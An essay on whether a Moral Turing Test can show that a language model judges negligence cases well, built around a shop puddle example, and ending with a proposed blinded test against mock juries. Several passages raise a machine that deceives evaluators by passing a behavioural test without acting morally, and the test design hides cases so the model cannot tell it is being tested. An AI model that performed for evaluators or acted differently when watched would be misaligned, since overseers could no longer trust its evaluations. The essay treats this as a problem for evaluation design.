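A trained language model consists of billions of numbers, and no norm such as "count an ignored warning against the shop" is written among them. The model can write out such a norm when a user asks, but its stated reasons don't always reveal what decided its answer. Researchers can identify components inside the model that affect a verdict, which helps to explain the cases they have examined. They can't yet predict from those components how the model will judge the next spill.

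A developer could split the work between a language model and a short program. The model would read the file and fill in a form about how long the puddle was there, who knew of it and how many staff were on duty. The program would then apply a written rule to the form. The inspector could verify the program completely, but not the form-filling, where much of the judgment happens. If the form had no box for whether a person had fainted, the program would never take that into account.

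Negligence raises another difficulty, with or without language models, because verification works best when the norm is a rule. An inspector can confirm that a machine applies a three-minute limit, but she would learn almost nothing about its verdicts from finding the words "take reasonable care" in its code. The designers could make verification easier by replacing the words with a number, but the machine would then no longer be making the judgment the moral conception requires. Even successful verification would establish only that the machine follows its norms, and someone would still have to argue that those norms are the right ones.

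Language models therefore don't meet the strict standard. Jurors don't either, since they rarely give reasons and nobody can inspect their deliberations. But nobody designs jurors, and Arnold and Scheutz can reasonably expect more of people who choose how to build a machine. Examiners can still inspect language models in a weaker way, by changing the facts of a case and seeing what happens to the verdict. This gives good evidence about the cases they try, but not the guarantee that reading an explicit rule can give.

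### A sufficient test, and whether it is Turing's

Einar Duenger Bohn, a philosopher at the University of Agder in Norway, disagrees with them about the value of a behavioural test. In his 2024 defence of the Moral Turing Test, he calls it a good "sufficiency test" for an artificial intelligence acting morally.

A test is sufficient for some property if everything that passes has the property, even if some things that have it fail. A fingerprint on the till is enough to show that someone touched it, but a person in gloves can touch it and leave no print. So the machine that honestly admits to having no feet and the decent neighbour who argues badly are not counterexamples, because nothing follows about their morals from their failing the test. To refute the claim that passing is sufficient, a critic needs something that passes but doesn't act morally, and a skilled deceiver is an obvious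 candidate.

The University of Agder's *Skeptical about conscious machines* quotes Bohn comparing artificial consciousness to a great actor who plays Hamlet without becoming him. A critic could use this comparison against Bohn's test, because a machine might play a moral agent without being one.

Whether that works depends on what acting morally is. An actor who plays a man in pain need not be in pain, but an actor who plays a mathematician and works out a real sum on stage has worked out the sum, whatever he feels. If acting morally is like doing the sum, good enough behaviour can be sufficient for it, and a defender of the test can doubt that machines are conscious. If acting morally requires a particular motive, it is more like being in pain, because a perfect performance can lack that motive. A critic who says that the machine merely imitates still has to say which comparison is right.

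Diane Proudfoot's reply to Bohn, *Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test* (2024), separates the moral test from Turing's own. Her earlier work on Turing helps show how much the two tests differ. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* sets out three readings of what success in the imitation game means. On the behaviourist reading, thinking is nothing more than behaving as if one thinks. On the inductive reading, success is evidence that the machine imitates, or perhaps duplicates, the relevant features of a thinking person's brain. On the response-dependence reading, a machine thinks if people in the game react to it as a thinker.

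Proudfoot defends the last of these. In *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* she finds no basis for behaviourism in Turing's 1950 paper, and she cites an earlier version of the game, with chess, from a report he wrote in 1948. Turing remarked there that whether we regard something as intelligent depends on our own state of mind and training as well as on the thing itself. Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, quotes the criterion she draws from Turing. Roughly, a thing is intelligent if, in an unrestricted imitation game in the actual world, it "appears intelligent to an average interrogator". (Wheeler thinks her analysis falls short.)

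The word "unrestricted" already excludes the Moral Turing Test. The pass marks also differ. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often in the computer's game as in a game where a man pretends to be a woman. If interrogators catch both the man and the computer 70% of the time, the computer does well by Turing's standard but fails the moral test, because 70% is far above chance.

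The response-dependence reading is also harder to accept for morality than for intelligence. Being intelligent is arguably partly a matter of how one strikes other people, but a verdict that strikes the average person as fair may still be unfair, as most defenders of cognitivist ethics would insist. Someone who shares Bohlen's view might hesitate to agree, because Bohlen's reasonable man expresses public opinion about what people owe one another. But even someone with that view could say that an average interrogator had been fooled by a well-written verdict that ignored the customer's warning.

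Bohn (2025) replied to Proudfoot in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test*. A defender of a sufficiency test can concede the history, since a test could be sufficient for acting morally even if it had nothing to do with Turing. But the defender then can't rely on the reputation of Turing's test and has to argue directly that nothing could pass without acting morally. That argument has to deal with the deceiver. Antipov (2025), writing about the test in connection with bioethics, thinks a pass can show that a system is ethically safe but can't prove that it is a moral agent. But even safety seems like a lot to infer from a conversation.

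### Behaving as if moral

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm judge machines by their behaviour for the practical reason that people can judge each other only by behaviour too. We call someone generous because she acts generously. They would therefore use a Moral Turing Test to find out whether a robot behaves as if it were moral, at least by the standards society normally accepts. They regard a pass as only an early step towards an artificial moral agent, and they leave aside whether the machine has free will or consciousness.

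Gerdes and Øhrstrøm also separate reasoning about what is right from deciding to do it, a distinction they take from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. Deciding involves a conflict between ethics and self-interest, so a genuine decider must be able to choose her own interest while knowing it is wrong. The clerk can do this, for example by leaving the puddle because mopping would ruin her shoes. A robot doesn't need such freedom to pass the test, but Gerdes and Øhrstrøm think it must be able to represent what it is to act freely.

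For this they use Arthur Prior's branching time, in which each moment leads to several possible futures. They then consider what a logic of obligation should add. One candidate is the principle that whatever is obligatory is possible:

O F(x)p → M F(x)p

Here F(x)p means that p will be true after a time x, O means "it is obligatory that" and M means "it is possible that". Let p be "the floor is dry" and x be one minute. If the only clerk is holding up a person who has fainted, and the floor stays wet for the next minute in every future possible for her, then by this principle she has no duty to dry it within a minute. A judge without a representation like this could not distinguish her from the clerk who was worried about her shoes. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm leave open which principles of this kind designers should accept.

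Gerdes and Øhrstrøm illustrate the limits of the approach with the film *I, Robot* (2004). After a car accident, a robot rescues a detective, Spooner, from a river and leaves a 12-year-old girl to drown because it calculates that he has a 45% chance of surviving and she has an 11% chance. Spooner is sure that a human would have saved the girl. They side with him, drawing on the Danish philosopher K. E. Løgstrup, who held that ethics begins with the trust one person places in another and that no calculation can replace concern for that person. They conclude that every formal system of moral reasoning will have unacceptable consequences in some situation.

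A scene from a film can't establish that about every system, and it isn't obvious that the robot was wrong. Doctors with too few ventilators also consider who is likely to live. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm accept that people have to revise their own moral rules when real cases go badly, so the limitation isn't unique to machines. But the scene shows a weakness in the comparative test. Only judges who agreed with Spooner would rate the robot as less moral than a human who dived for the girl, so whether the same rescue passed would depend on who sat on the panel, much as Stahl feared.

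Anthony Beavers worries about what would happen to the word "moral" if people came to rely on such tests. *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism* begins with Turing's prediction that, by the end of the twentieth century, people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Beavers suggests that this may have come true partly because "thinking" came to mean a kind of computation and lost its connection with thoughtfulness, insight and wisdom. He calls his phone smart, for example, but doesn't consider it wise.

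The Moral Turing Test could do the same to "moral". If behaviour alone decides who is moral, conscience and intention are no longer part of what the word means, and people may start to see them as optional in one another. Stahl saw a similar problem with counting machines as moral because they do good simply by functioning, since even a working water tap would then be moral.

The law of negligence gives some reason to be less alarmed than *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism* suggests. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* the court refused to excuse the defendant merely because he had honestly used his best judgment. Courts have measured people's conduct by an outward standard ever since, yet people still seem to understand what a conscience is. But that standard applies to the people on trial. Jurors swear an oath to try the case honestly, which would be pointless if only their verdict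 mattered. The worry therefore has more force for a machine that replaces jurors than for one that does a job like mopping floors.

### A test for the spill

To meet the strongest of these objections, an examiner could stop asking the machine to imitate a human and directly compare its verdicts on reasonableness with human ones. Most of the 69 evaluations that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed use carefully prepared scenarios. A better starting point would be 400 unpublished files from closed negligence cases, with all their details, including witness statements, cleaning rotas and the price of rice.

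A mock jury deliberates on each file and writes down its verdict and reasons. The machine gets the same file mixed in with its routine work, so that the examiner sees how it judges when nothing marks the case as a test. Lawyers then question both sides and introduce a new fact, for example that the clerk was looking after someone who had fainted. Editors put the two sets of reasons into the same style and length, and the jury's foreman checks that they haven't improved or weakened its argument. (If every file gets its own twelve jurors, the examiner needs 4,800 of them, which may explain why nobody runs such tests.)

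For each file, a different assessor reads both evaluations and chooses the better one, without guessing who produced them. The examiner fixes the pass mark in advance. Suppose she considers the machine good enough if assessors would prefer its evaluation at least 45% of the time. She then requires 197 wins out of 400, because a machine with a true rate of only 45% would reach that mark in just under 5% of such trials. The mark is strict enough that a machine exactly as good as the juries would miss it more than a third of the time. With 1,000 files, the mark would be 477, and an equally good machine would miss it only about 7% of the time.

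Assessors will disagree about morality, so she recruits people who give different weight to the customer's safety and the shop's freedom, and publishes each group's results separately. If the machine does well only with those who favour shops, she has learned more about its leanings than about its competence.

She also makes two altered copies of every file. In one, only the owner's name is different. A language model's answers can vary from run to run, so this change should alter the verdict no more often than rerunning the original file does. In the other copy, nobody warned the staff about the puddle, which should weaken the case against the shop, even if the verdict sometimes stays the same. Before looking at the new verdicts, she tries to predict them from the machine's stated reasons, adapting the method of Mayne and colleagues. This is the weaker kind of inspection, but it is the part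 of the test that a machine can't pass just by writing well.

A machine that passed the test would have matched juries on ordinary negligence cases and given some evidence that it decides them on the relevant facts. It could still share a mistake with the jurors and assessors. If they underestimate what shops owe to customers who walk unsteadily, a machine that also underestimates it can pass, and only a moral argument from outside the test would expose the error. Véliz could accept the result and still regard the machine as a moral zombie, because the test doesn't require it to feel anything. If the machine ruled against a shop owner, a person would still need to be accountable to the owner for the order to pay.

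The result would also become outdated. The 400 files are all closed cases, so none would involve a situation that has not yet arisen, such as a shop switching off its cleaning robot to save electricity. The examiner could add new cases every year, but the machine would already have judged the first case of each new kind before being tested on any like it.
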